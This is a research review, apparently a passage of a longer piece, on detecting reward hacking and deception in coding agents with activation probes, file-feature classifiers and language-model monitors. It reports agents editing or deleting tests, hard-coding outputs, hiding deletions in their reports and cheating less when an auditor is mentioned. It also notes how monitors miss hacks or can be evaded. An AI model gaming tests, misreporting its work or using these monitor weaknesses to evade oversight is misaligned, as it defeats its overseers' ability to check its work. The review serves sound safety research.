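*HACKTRACE*, the October 2026 study behind the large dataset of Qwen3-8B runs, does this. The agent gets a competitive-programming problem and up to three turns of 600 tokens each. In each turn it writes complete files, and the system runs them and returns the results. In half of the study's design, the agent can edit `test.py`. In the other half the tests are read-only, so it can hack only through its solution, for example by printing the expected answers.

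The prompts encourage hacks, but the ability to edit the tests seems to matter more than the most provocative wording. When Jiang and colleagues removed the phrase "by any means necessary" from the editable-test prompt, the agent hacked in 19.5% of 3,040 runs, compared with 16.3% of the original test runs. The revised prompt still presented passing the tests as the agent's only goal.

Their best detector adds four scores together, after putting them on the same scale:

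- the live probe, which averages the eight most suspicious tokens in the agent's last turn
- the highest average score over any 32 consecutive tokens
- the total from 88 simpler probes, which use activations from 22 layers
- a classifier that uses no activations, only 22 features of the finished files, such as deleted test cases or expected answers copied into the solution

The researchers compare this combination with its parts and with two other methods. The first is a self-report probe. After the agent finishes, the researchers show the model the files, add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and insert the answer "Yes". The probe then scores the activation at the end of that answer. Since the answer is always the same, the method doesn't depend on the model answering truthfully. The second is a text monitor that uses Qwen3-8B to read the problem and the final files and classify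 whether they contain a shortcut.

The AUCs below compare hacked and clean attempts at the same problem. The last column gives the share of hacks caught at a 1% false positive rate when the agent could edit the tests.

| Detector | Added time | AUC, all problems | AUC, editable tests | Hacks caught, editable tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 8.4 ms | 0.997 | 0.996 | 98% |
| Live probe alone | 3.2 ms | 0.987 | 0.981 | 71% |
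| File features alone | 1.2 ms | 0.985 | 0.991 | 93% |
| Self-report probe | 30.8 ms | 0.993 | 0.990 | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B as monitor | 35.7 ms | 0.785 | 0.672 | 6% |

The small differences in AUC at the top of the table mean little, because the combined detector leads the self-report probe by 0.004, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that errors in unchecked labels could shift such comparisons by up to 0.006. The catch rates differ far more. For test manipulation, the file features do better than the live probe, and adding the activations to the file features raises the catch rate from 93% to 98%. The file features had an advantage, because the model that labelled the runs also saw a structural comparison of the old and new tests.

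Activations are more useful when the tests are read-only. In that setting, the live probe reaches an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.973 for the file features. The live probe also separates hacks from honest but wrong programs with an AUC of 0.993 on the read-only problems. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies reaches 0.981 on the same comparison, so the text already contains most of the evidence.

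The live probe's weaker result on edited tests may be due more to when it reads the activations than to the activations themselves. When the researchers fed the finished files back through Qwen3-8B and probed the activations from that pass, they caught 96.5% of the hacks at a 1% false positive rate. This takes about 32 ms, so it loses most of the speed advantage.

The probes also caught some hacks that the prompt hadn't invited. In the 4,000 read-only runs with a neutral prompt, the live probe caught 73% of the 37 hacks and flagged 0.1% of honest runs. With so few hacks, the catch rate is a rough estimate.

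These results don't show that a probe beats a good monitor. The only language-model monitor in the comparison is Qwen3-8B, a small model answering a single yes-or-no question, and a frontier model might do much better. Qwen3-8B did well on read-only problems, with an AUC of 0.995, but missed most of the edited tests.

### What happens when the label changes

*HACKTRACE* labels each run for both attempted and successful hacks, and the choice of label matters more than the choice of detector. Only 294 of the 11,003 attempted hacks in the editable-test training runs count as successes. A detector trained on the success label is therefore trained to give about 97% of those attempts the same label as honest work.

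The next table shows how well each detector ranks attempted hacks above honest runs when the agent can edit the tests.

| Detector | Trained on attempts | Trained on successes |
|---|---|---|
| Live probe | 0.981 | 0.650 |
| 88 simpler probes | 0.962 | 0.303 |
| File features | 0.991 | 0.246 |
| Self-report probe | 0.990 | 0.149 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate attempted hacks as less suspicious than honest runs. The file features fail in the same way as the probes, so activations can't be the cause. Most of the successful hacks in the training data came from the read-only problems, which could also have skewed the results, but the gap remained when Jiang and colleagues trained only on editable-test runs with equal numbers of positive examples. A set of simple probes scored 0.941 when trained on attempts and 0.435 when trained on successes.

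The 88 simpler probes also rank successful hacks less accurately when trained on attempts (0.752) than when trained on successes (0.987). An operator who wants to find fraudulent passes might therefore prefer the success label, but measuring how often an agent tries to cheat requires the attempt label. The choice makes much less difference on read-only problems, where most attempts succeed.

### Catching a hack before the turn ends

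In *HACKTRACE*, the files run only after the agent finishes its turn, so an early alarm could stop a hack from taking effect. Jiang and colleagues tested how early a probe could raise one by replaying finished runs and scoring only the first part of the last turn. The live probe's AUC was 0.917 halfway through, 0.949 at three quarters and 0.982 at 90%. At three quarters, asking the model whether it had responded truthfully gave an AUC of 0.902.

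With editable tests, the live probe reached 0.887 after a tenth of the last turn. The earlier turns were still in the model's context and may already have contained a hack, so the probe may have been detecting a past hack rather than predicting a new one. The researchers also measured progress by the length of the turn, not by when the hack began, so the results don't show whether the probe would raise an alarm before the agent wrote the edit.

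A probe can also trigger a correction inside the model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses an especially simple kind of probe. Its direction is the average activation on hacked examples minus the average on honest ones:

w = mean(h | hack) − mean(h | honest)

According to the paper, this makes hacks easy to monitor. When the score passes a threshold, the system adjusts the activations to limit the score while the model is still writing. The method also reduced hacking in tasks outside coding, although the researchers have not yet tested it on models trained to evade probes. *HACKTRACE* instead uses its probe as a penalty during reinforcement learning, which can discourage cheating but can also teach a model to evade the probe.

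### A hack probe is not a deception probe

*HACKTRACE* trained its probes on labels for the final files, not for what the agent said about them. The agent also had little reason to deceive anyone, because it was told in the read-only prompt that printing the expected outputs counted as success. In 93% of the hacks on the read-only test problems, the agent named the shortcut in a code comment. A probe could score almost perfectly on these runs without responding to deception.

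The probes don't depend entirely on such comments. Jiang and colleagues also scored 2,132 solutions from later training runs, 233 of them hacks, after choosing only solutions whose code contained none of the giveaway words, such as "hardcode", "expected" and "cheat". A version of the probe that pools tokens differently still reached an AUC of 0.980. But this shows only that it can detect hacks the agent hasn't announced, which can still be obvious from the code.

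The self-report probe's question is about truthfulness, but its training labels record hacks, so it is also a hack probe. Hack probes can help an operator find hacks, but their training doesn't teach them to distinguish concealed hacks from disclosed ones. Deception probes, by contrast, are trained on examples that contain no test manipulation, and only experiments can show whether they respond to it.

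### When the label marks the model

In March 2026, seven months before *HACKTRACE*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao tracked reward hacking in models' activations as the models generated text (*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*). They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Falcon3. For each model, they trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour), one on ordinary instructions and the other on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of everyday tasks with answers that exploit the scoring method.

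The detector first runs the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Logistic regression then learns to tell the two adapters apart. The final score is an average over tokens and the model's last four layers.

To test the detector, the researchers trained new adapters on data in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples showed hacking. The detector's average score rose with that share, though less steadily in Qwen. The score also changed differently over time in each model, starting high and falling as Llama reasoned but rising towards the end in Qwen.

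Jiang and colleagues point out that these training labels identify which version of the model wrote the text, regardless of the behaviour the text shows. An honest answer from the hacking adapter would still count as a positive example. The detector could therefore learn the adapter's style or any other trace of its training. The rising scores don't rule this out, because an adapter trained on more hacking examples should resemble the hacking adapter more closely in style as well as in behaviour.

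Wilhelm and colleagues also compared the detector's classifications with GPT-4o's judgements of individual answers, which is a better test. On the mixed adapters, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. But F1 can be high simply because hacks are common. If 80% of the answers were hacks, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.89. A more convincing test would compare hacked and honest answers from the same adapter, much as *HACKTRACE* compares attempts by the same model at the same problem.

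### Where a simple check may be enough

Probes may add little on tasks where a program can verify the result. The operator can run hidden tests to catch an agent that special-cases the visible ones, and can compare the test file with the original to catch edits. Reinforcement learning may also favour crude hacks over carefully disguised ones, because it strengthens only behaviour that the model already produces occasionally, and models probably produce crude hacks more often.

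The *HACKTRACE* results support much of this argument. Seven features of the solution file, such as how many expected outputs appear in it, give an AUC of 0.983 among read-only runs that pass the visible tests. Jiang and colleagues say that activations add little accuracy on those runs. They also repeated the editable-test study with Llama 3.1 8B, whose hacks were almost all test edits. The file features alone scored 0.995, the live probe 0.920, and the combined detector 0.987.

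Speed favors a probe over a large monitor, but a simple check is faster still. A few milliseconds also don't matter much for a single run. Qwen3-8B takes about 25 ms to write one token, so a full turn of 600 tokens takes around 15 seconds, and even the self-report probe adds only about 0.2% to that.

A better reason to use probes is that they can score a turn before the model finishes it, whereas a check on the files has to wait until they are written. In many settings, though, the operator could get most of this benefit by checking each finished edit before running it. Early scores matter more if the operator wants to correct the model as it writes.

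Probes would be most valuable for hacks that no test reveals, such as shortcuts in tasks with no verifiable answer, but there they may be poor at detecting unfamiliar tricks, as monitors are. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of the training examples, the live probe's AUC on it fell from 0.968 to 0.764, although leaving out hard-coded answers made almost no difference. On a different set of coding tasks, with solutions written by another model, the live probe's AUC was only 0.634, while the version with different pooling reached 0.917.

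Neither study directly tests the strongest claim for probes, that they can catch cheating that leaves no sign in the text. Wilhelm and colleagues say that their detector often finds hacking when the output looks harmless, but they score it against GPT-4o's judgment of that output. *HACKTRACE* relies on GPT-5.4's judgment of the files and test results. If a probe correctly flagged a hack that these models couldn't detect, both studies would count it as a false alarm.

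## The case that current labels cannot support a verdict

To score a deception detector, researchers first have to decide which runs were deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet do this confidently enough. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai co-wrote the 2025 paper on linear deception probes.

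Smith and colleagues are concerned with strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Whether a run qualifies depends on the model's beliefs and goals, which researchers have to infer. They claim that without confidently labelled examples, nobody can show that a detector works on the cases that matter most, though they don't claim that detectors fail.

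### Reflexes and strategies

The paper adapts a scale from research on animals. Passive deception needs no behaviour, as when a stick insect's shape fools predators. Conditioned deception is an instinctive or habitual response to circumstances, as when an opossum plays dead. Tactical deception, which the paper also calls complex, depends on what the deceiver expects someone else to believe. For example, a poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to fold.

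It can be hard to tell a habit from a tactic. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then runs out and plays. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by acting sceptical. If the dog keeps whining in the same way, habit is the more likely explanation.

Smith and colleagues want to separate strategic from reflexive deception because the two may have little in common inside a model. A detector could catch every strategic lie and miss every reflexive one, or the reverse, and a test set that mixes them would hide this. The researchers also think developers can use ordinary methods to measure reflexive deception and train it away, whereas a strategic model might try to defeat the measurement.

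Smith and colleagues give one example that resembles test manipulation. A model summarises loan applications, and a second copy of it makes the decision. Training rewards the pair for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalises any summary that mentions nationality. The model learns to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which gets past the monitor. It may be planning to hide its bias, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the training task is so narrow, but they say only further experiments could settle it.

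### Three problems with labelling the leap-year run

The leap-year agent deleted `test_leap_day`, then reported that it had fixed the bug and that all tests passed. Each of the paper's three labelling problems is a reason to hesitate before calling that report deceptive.

The agent may have deleted the test and left the deletion out of its report by reflex. If deleting a failing test sometimes earned a reward in training, the model may have learned to do it whenever a test keeps failing. Successful runs also tend to end with a message that the tests pass, so the model may write that message after any clean result. The agent mentioned in its reasoning that removing the test would give a clean run, which suggests that it deleted the test deliberately, but it gave no reason for leaving the deletion out of the report.

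The second problem is that the model may be roleplaying. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, snapping to attention and then assuring him that everything was secure. MASK would label this reply dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The same doubt applies to staged coding runs in which a prompt tells an agent to sabotage a task and hide it. The agent's false report follows its instructions, so it is unclear whom the agent is trying to fool. The leap-year user asked for an ordinary bug fix, so roleplay is a less natural explanation there, though the agent might still have taken the task for an exercise.

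Third, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept to this claim under questioning and gave it up only when they presented strong evidence or used prompts resembling jailbreaks. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the plain instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest answer. In the leap-year project, a note calling the old date tests obsolete might similarly persuade the agent that its code was right and the test wrong. The agent would then be sincere in claiming to have fixed the bug, even if the same model would spot the error when shown the code alone.

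### Telling a lie from a habit or a mistake

The report is a lie only if the agent believed, as it wrote, that the bug was still there. It is strategic deception only if the agent also chose its words for their effect on the user. A report written out of habit can meet the first condition without the second, and an honest mistake meets neither.

Repeating a run with one thing changed might distinguish these explanations, which a single run can't do. Smith and colleagues recommend counterfactual tests of this kind. The table lists such tests for the leap-year run, with the result expected under each explanation.

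| Change to the run | Strategic deception | Trained habit | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a copy of the agent, with nothing at stake, whether the bug remains | It answers yes, unless it keeps up the lie | It answers yes | It answers no |
| Just before the report, insert a log of the failed test and the deletion | It still hides the deletion | It still hides the deletion | It corrects the report |
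| Tell the agent that the user can already see every deleted test | It admits the deletion | The report stays the same | The report stays the same |

All of these tests have confounds. For example, telling the agent that the user can see deletions may also prompt it to mention them, which could change even a habitual report. Researchers have tried something close to each test, though mostly outside coding.

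The neutral question is part of a customer-service benchmark described in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026). Before the conversation starts, the model has to say what the customer is owed. A later false denial can count as a lie only if the model answers correctly. This rules out ignorance, but the model's belief could still change once the conversation begins. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) suggest that their own labels may have this problem, because a model playing a company's press officer may hold different beliefs while in the role. About a quarter of their labels changed on review.

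*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) studies agents that act without authorisation. Some of these agents asked for permission after they had already acted and, when the approver refused, reported that they had been unable to go ahead. Showing them the true record of their actions just before the report lowered the rate of these false reports only from 0.80 to 0.71, so forgetfulness can't explain most of them. A trained habit of reporting the latest refusal still could, because it would produce the same report with or without the record.

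*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested seven models on 20 small Python tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. The prompt told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also said that a task would be accepted when all tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated. The other five often did, mostly by changing their own code to satisfy the faulty test. In half of the runs, the prompt added that a human auditor would review every file change.

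| Model | Cheated, no auditor mentioned | Cheated, auditor mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |

The results don't fit well with a simple split between models that were calculating (GPT-5.6 and Kimi) and models that were following a habit (the other three). Kimi reacted most strongly to the auditor but at least partly disclosed every hack, so a model can react to being watched without being deceitful. Qwen and DeepSeek cheated about as often with the auditor as without, but their reasoning mentioned the risk of detection far more often when the auditor was present. The table also measures cheating, whereas the leap-year test would measure what the agent reports. The comparisons between models were exploratory, and the auditor's effect across the five originally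 planned models fell short of significance.

Ozer and Nti also tried a short instruction saying that the specification took priority, that the agent should leave the faulty test failing, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. Cheating stopped in all 280 runs. Much of the original cheating therefore probably came from how the models resolved conflicting instructions. But the result doesn't show whether the cheating was strategic or habitual, since a direct order might override either.

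### Workarounds for agents

One way to avoid judging intent is to look for known falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) do this and accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: clear evidence in the conversation, its answer to a neutral question, or training in which it could only have done well by learning the fact. Evidence in the conversation suits coding agents, because the output of a failed test is in the transcript. Smith and colleagues object that the same problems arise here, since a model can state a falsehood by reflex, in character or after a change of belief. These objections are weaker when the agent saw the test fail a few steps earlier, but they still apply, because it may have decided that the test was wrong.

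Labels that cover only known falsehoods also miss a common way of concealing a hack, with statements that are true but misleading. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude such statements. They would count "I fixed the leap-year bug" if the agent knew it had not, but not a report that said only "all tests pass". Ozer and Nti had two AI judges read the reports from all 467 runs with cheating. The judges agreed that the report misrepresented the code in 101 runs and clearly explained the conflict in 142. Most of the other reports left out the conflict or disclosed only part of it. One described a deliberately wrong temperature conversion as a "calibration expectation".

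A second workaround is to label runs using the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models when the reasoning states an intention to deceive. But it labels every deceptive run without such a statement as honest, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a detector finds unspoken deception. Written reasoning is also better evidence of knowledge than of intent. In 97% of Ozer and Nti's cheating runs, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted, and in 35% it considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice. Both figures may be too low, because GPT-5.6 and Gemini provide only summaries of their reasoning.

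The workaround closest to test manipulation is to study models "in the wild", doing real tasks. Smith and colleagues concede that coding agents could provide convincing evidence of deceit in this setting, because agents act as well as make statements. They regard actions that contradict someone's words as the most convincing evidence of deceit, whereas a chatbot that contradicts itself leaves only two statements to choose between. They are also optimistic about studying reward hacking in complex environments.

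Even so, they think that when training leads a model to modify tests, the behaviour is probably reflexive. They present no experiment on coding agents to support this, and Ozer and Nti's transcripts suggest that it is too simple an explanation for the hack itself. An agent that notices the conflict, weighs its options and considers who will check is doing more than reacting by reflex, as an opossum does. The final report could still be reflexive, because an agent could plan a hack carefully and then close with the same cheerful summary it writes after every task.

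### Labels that don't depend on intent

A detector can be useful even if nobody knows why the agent misbehaved. A user needs to know that a test has disappeared, regardless of whether the cause was a plan, a habit or a mistake. Smith and colleagues accept this, and say a precisely specified behaviour would be a useful target, though a different one from strategic deception.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that researchers need only a clear definition and a measurement to claim that a model behaves in a certain way at a certain rate. To claim that an internal goal caused the behavior, researchers need interventions that rule out other causes. Gupta and colleagues also consider the objection that waiting for strong evidence is reckless when missing a real danger could be catastrophic. They reply that precaution can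 justify acting on weak evidence, including by monitoring models, but can't justify describing that evidence as strong.

Test manipulation is easy to define precisely. *EPISTEME* (2026) uses ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict their specifications. To pass, an agent must tamper with the test file or tailor its code to the faulty test, and a program can check for both.

The agent's report can also be compared with a log. In *Truthgate* (2026), the host computer records every file the agent writes and reruns the original tests at the end. If the agent declares the task done after seeing a test fail or editing the tests, the run counts as a hidden or a disclosed failure, depending on whether the report admits what happened. A judge is needed only to assess what the report admits. In a pilot of 36 runs, a small Qwen model never hid a failure, so the pilot shows how runs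 are labelled but can't show how well the labels capture concealment.

*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, sets a stricter standard. The judge must find evidence in the run that the agent knew of a failure or a skipped check and then claimed otherwise. Editing a test or submitting code that fails a hidden test does not count as deception in itself. This standard brings back the question of what the agent believed, but in a form that judges can often answer from a log.

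A similar difficulty affects classifiers that try to flag intentional misalignment, in which an agent knowingly breaks its developer's rules. If a monitor only has to catch deleted tests, a red team playing the attacker can search for runs in which the agent deletes a test and the monitor raises no alarm, and each of these runs is clearly a miss.

If the classifier should flag only deliberate test deletions, a red team's search for missed cases stops working. The easiest way for the red team to get a deletion past the classifier is to remove the incriminating reasoning from the transcript. Without that reasoning, the deletion could be an honest error, so nobody can tell whether the classifier was wrong to let it pass. The classifier can still find blatant cases worth reading, but its miss rate on subtle ones is unknown.

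### Which labels the doubts affect

Most of these doubts don't apply to the hack label, because it doesn't depend on what the agent was thinking. An agent that deletes a test by reflex has still removed a check on its work. The same is true of an agent that sincerely believes the test is obsolete, unless the user gave it permission to decide that.

The hack label is doubtful when the instructions are unclear. In *HACKTRACE*'s read-only runs, an agent could earn the label just by doing what the prompt described as success. Ozer and Nti forbade editing the test file, so the 27 runs with edits are plain violations. But they didn't originally say whether the tests or the specification took priority, so special-casing in their runs is less clearly a violation. Researchers can remove this kind of doubt by writing clearer prompts, without having to settle what a model believes.

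The doubts also barely weaken the label for misleading reports, which requires evidence of what the agent knew only to rule out honest errors. All three of Smith and colleagues' problems apply to the label "strategic deception", and training a model to lie doesn't avoid them. Cooney and colleagues found that many models trained this way had not been shown to disbelieve what they said, so both good and bad detection results are hard to interpret.

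This criticism therefore does not undermine the high scores of hack probes in *HACKTRACE*. A deception probe's score is harder to interpret. A low score on the leap-year run could be a failure, or it could be correct, if the agent was acting out of habit.

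## Whether detectors built on staged cases respond to real test manipulation

Deception probes are trained on staged lies, typically replies a model wrote after being told to deceive. The leap-year agent had no such instruction, and it deleted `test_leap_day` by running a command rather than by making a statement. A probe can help detect test manipulation only if the agent's activations as it tampers with the test resemble those of a model telling a staged lie.

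Supporters of probes have reason to expect real test manipulation to resemble staged deception, since in both the model may be knowingly working against what someone wants from it. Sceptics reply that the agent may just be repeating something that training rewarded. Researchers can measure the resemblance without knowing the agent's intent, because they only need labels for whether it manipulated the tests.

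### Three directions in two small models

The most direct evidence comes from *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026), which trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 3B on LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test. The model could also write its own version of the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested doing so. After training, Phi-4-mini hacked the tests in 99.9% of its attempts at held-out problems, and Llama did so in 78.9%. The successful hacks typically replaced the whole test function with a line that printed a success message.

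Wu and Tang looked for shortcut-taking, deception, and evaluation awareness in the models' activations. For each, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences, matched in length and phrasing, about subjects other than coding. In one shortcut pair, a speaker judged on closed support tickets either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. In a deception pair, the speaker either pretends to cooperate while hiding its real goal or is open about that goal. The evaluation pairs contrast a speaker who thinks it is being tested with one who is simply interested in the problem.

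Wu and Tang took the activation at the last token of each sentence, from layers 60% to 75% of the way through the network. Each concept's direction is the average difference between the activations of the two sentences in a pair, taken over 60 pairs, and it is used as a probe to score new activations. On the 20 held-out pairs, all three directions ranked every pair correctly. Wu and Tang also recomputed the directions after reinforcement learning and found them almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99.

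The shortcut direction tracked hacking most closely. Its average score rose with the hacking rate in both models and stayed level when the models trained without access to the tests. It separated hacked from other attempts with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for control directions for verbosity, formality and code style. The deception score rose only modestly, and hacked and honest attempts had substantially overlapping scores. The evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and barely in Llama.

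Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking. The data fit that conclusion, but the comparison favours the shortcut direction. The sentences used to build that direction describe people gaming a metric, which is reward hacking in another setting, so the direction is close to a hack probe trained on descriptions of hacks. The deception sentences are mostly statements of hidden intentions, and a model can print a success message without having any.

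The models also had little opportunity to deceive, because they wrote code for an automatic scorer and no final report for a user. In their early attempts, which Wu and Tang call failed hacks, they wrote test functions with real assertions, which their own solutions then failed. They might have been trying to check their work. They later switched to printing success, which could be a habit learned from the reward. If so, a weak deception score would be correct.

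The 0.97 is also weaker evidence than the AUCs in *HACKTRACE* because it compares attempts at different problems, so some of the direction's accuracy could come just from responding to difficult problems.

### From one kind of lie to another

Transfer between two kinds of lie should be easier than transfer from a lie to a deleted test. Even so, it often fails.

In August 2026, a researcher took three sets of replies that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released: role-played lies, concealed insider trading, and deliberate underperformance on multiple-choice questions. For each of five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the researcher trained a probe on each set and tested it on the other two. The mean AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out replies from the same set, but only 0.468 across the 30 transfers. Probes trained on role-play did worst on deliberate underperformance, with AUROCs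 of 0.157 to 0.273, so they usually scored the deceptive answers as more honest than the honest ones.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for real monitoring. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the replies, so the probes read the activations of small models processing deceptive text they had not written. The formats also differed. Within the multiple-choice set, even the probe on the 1-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, which suggests that it detected a formatting cue.

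When a probe fails to transfer, the activations may still contain the information it needs. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) compared a probe trained on one source of deception with a probe trained on the target cases, which came from a different source. The second probe used only 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

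| Target | AUROC, trained elsewhere | AUROC, trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.869 |

An operator can find the better direction only with labelled examples of the target behaviour.

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025, tests transfer across a wider range of lies. It consists of replies by open models, each labelled as honest or a lie. In its instructed setting, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply is a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. Other settings involve secrets the model has learned to keep, or lies it tells when a question seems dangerous. Cooney and colleagues note that existing detectors had near-chance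 balanced accuracy in many of these settings, but they found label noise in the settings about dangerous questions.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran a follow-up on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and dishonest replies. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic-regression probe at two depths and an upper bound from a probe trained on the same kind of lie.

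| Kind of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Upper bound, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims something false about itself, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing hazardous information | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The upper bound comes from a slightly different method, a self-report probe like the one that Jiang and colleagues tested, so the gap isn't due only to the training examples. But changing the type of probe didn't close the gap, since none of the five types that Moustafa and colleagues trained on replies, including one that models interactions between activations, scored above 0.19 on the last kind of lie.

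They call this result "anti-transfer" and suggest that the model represents a denial of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe partly measures good behaviour. A model that says it doesn't know how to make a weapon is behaving as its safety training intended, while the honest reply admits to dangerous knowledge, so such a probe would rank the two replies the wrong way round. On another model, Gemma 2 27B, the corresponding AUROC was 0.35, so the reversal isn't equally strong across models.

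Training on more kinds of lie didn't solve the problem in this study. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and another on all three. This combined probe was not the best on any test set. The omission probe, whose training data is closest to a report that leaves out a deleted test, did best on the denials of hazardous knowledge but not on every test set.

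Other results are more encouraging. *Rift* (2026) reports a mean AUC of 0.873 when a deception probe moves between prompt formats within one model family. It also reports some transfer between families, but finds that prompt structure accounts for part of this transfer. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors trained on the MASK honesty benchmark worked reasonably well on DolusChat for Llama models, but on Qwen models, catching 90% of lies meant wrongly flagging more than 30% of truthful replies.

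Knowing what kind of deception to expect also helps. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe for each of 16 kinds and tested every probe on synthetic examples of each kind. The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about 3 expected by chance. A targeted probe can therefore beat a general one, but for half the kinds, the type of deception in the training data was a poor guide to which probe would work.

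Some failures that look like a gap between staged and real lies may have more to do with the subject of the lie. Cooney and colleagues found that the instruction-pair probe did badly on models trained to hide what they knew about a user's gender. When they produced the same behaviour with a prompt and no training, the probe's balanced accuracy was still near chance. By contrast, a probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" reached 0.85 on the prompted version and lost accuracy only on trained models. An experiment on test manipulation would have to vary the kind of behaviour and the way it arose separately to tell which one caused a probe to fail.

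### When two labels coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training labels alone can produce an AUROC far below 0.5, so a score that low does not necessarily mean that a model has learned to hide the truth.

In the demonstration game, the system prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the true value and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

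Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the answer that earns the reward is always the true value. Logistic regression uses only the activations and labels, so it finds the same weights whether the researcher calls the labels "true value" or "rewarded answer". Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

With rivals, a = 1 − t, so every positive case under one label is a negative case under the other. Let P be the chance that a random trial with t = 1 scores above a random trial with t = 0, Q the chance that it scores below, and T the chance of a tie. Then

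AUROC for the true value = P + T/2

AUROC for the rewarded answer = Q + T/2

Since P + Q + T = 1, the two AUROCs add up to 1. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.1 on rivals is also a rewarded-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.9, and its training data can't show which description is right.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every evaluated trial. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true value as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value could still be decoded from them.

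That second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. The flag's value also appears in the prompt, so the probe may have been reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both roles again reached 1.000, but only in deeper layers, and none of the models tested on this version lied reliably.

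Aliasing doesn't always invert a probe's scores. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag's value, and the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on them. Checking a probe on more honest cases doesn't reveal whether its scores are inverted. For one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained under that prompt with one trained under a different prompt and then frozen. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out allies, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively.

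Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognise correct programs, using only projects with reliable tests. In those projects, every correct program passes and every incorrect one fails, so the probe may have learned either "this is correct" or "this will pass". The researcher then applies the probe to tasks whose tests contradict the specification, as in Ozer and Nti's experiment, where correct programs fail and programs that special-case the faulty test pass.

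| Program | Correct? | Passes? | Probe scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest solutions | Yes | No | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |
| Three special-cased solutions | No | Yes | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 |

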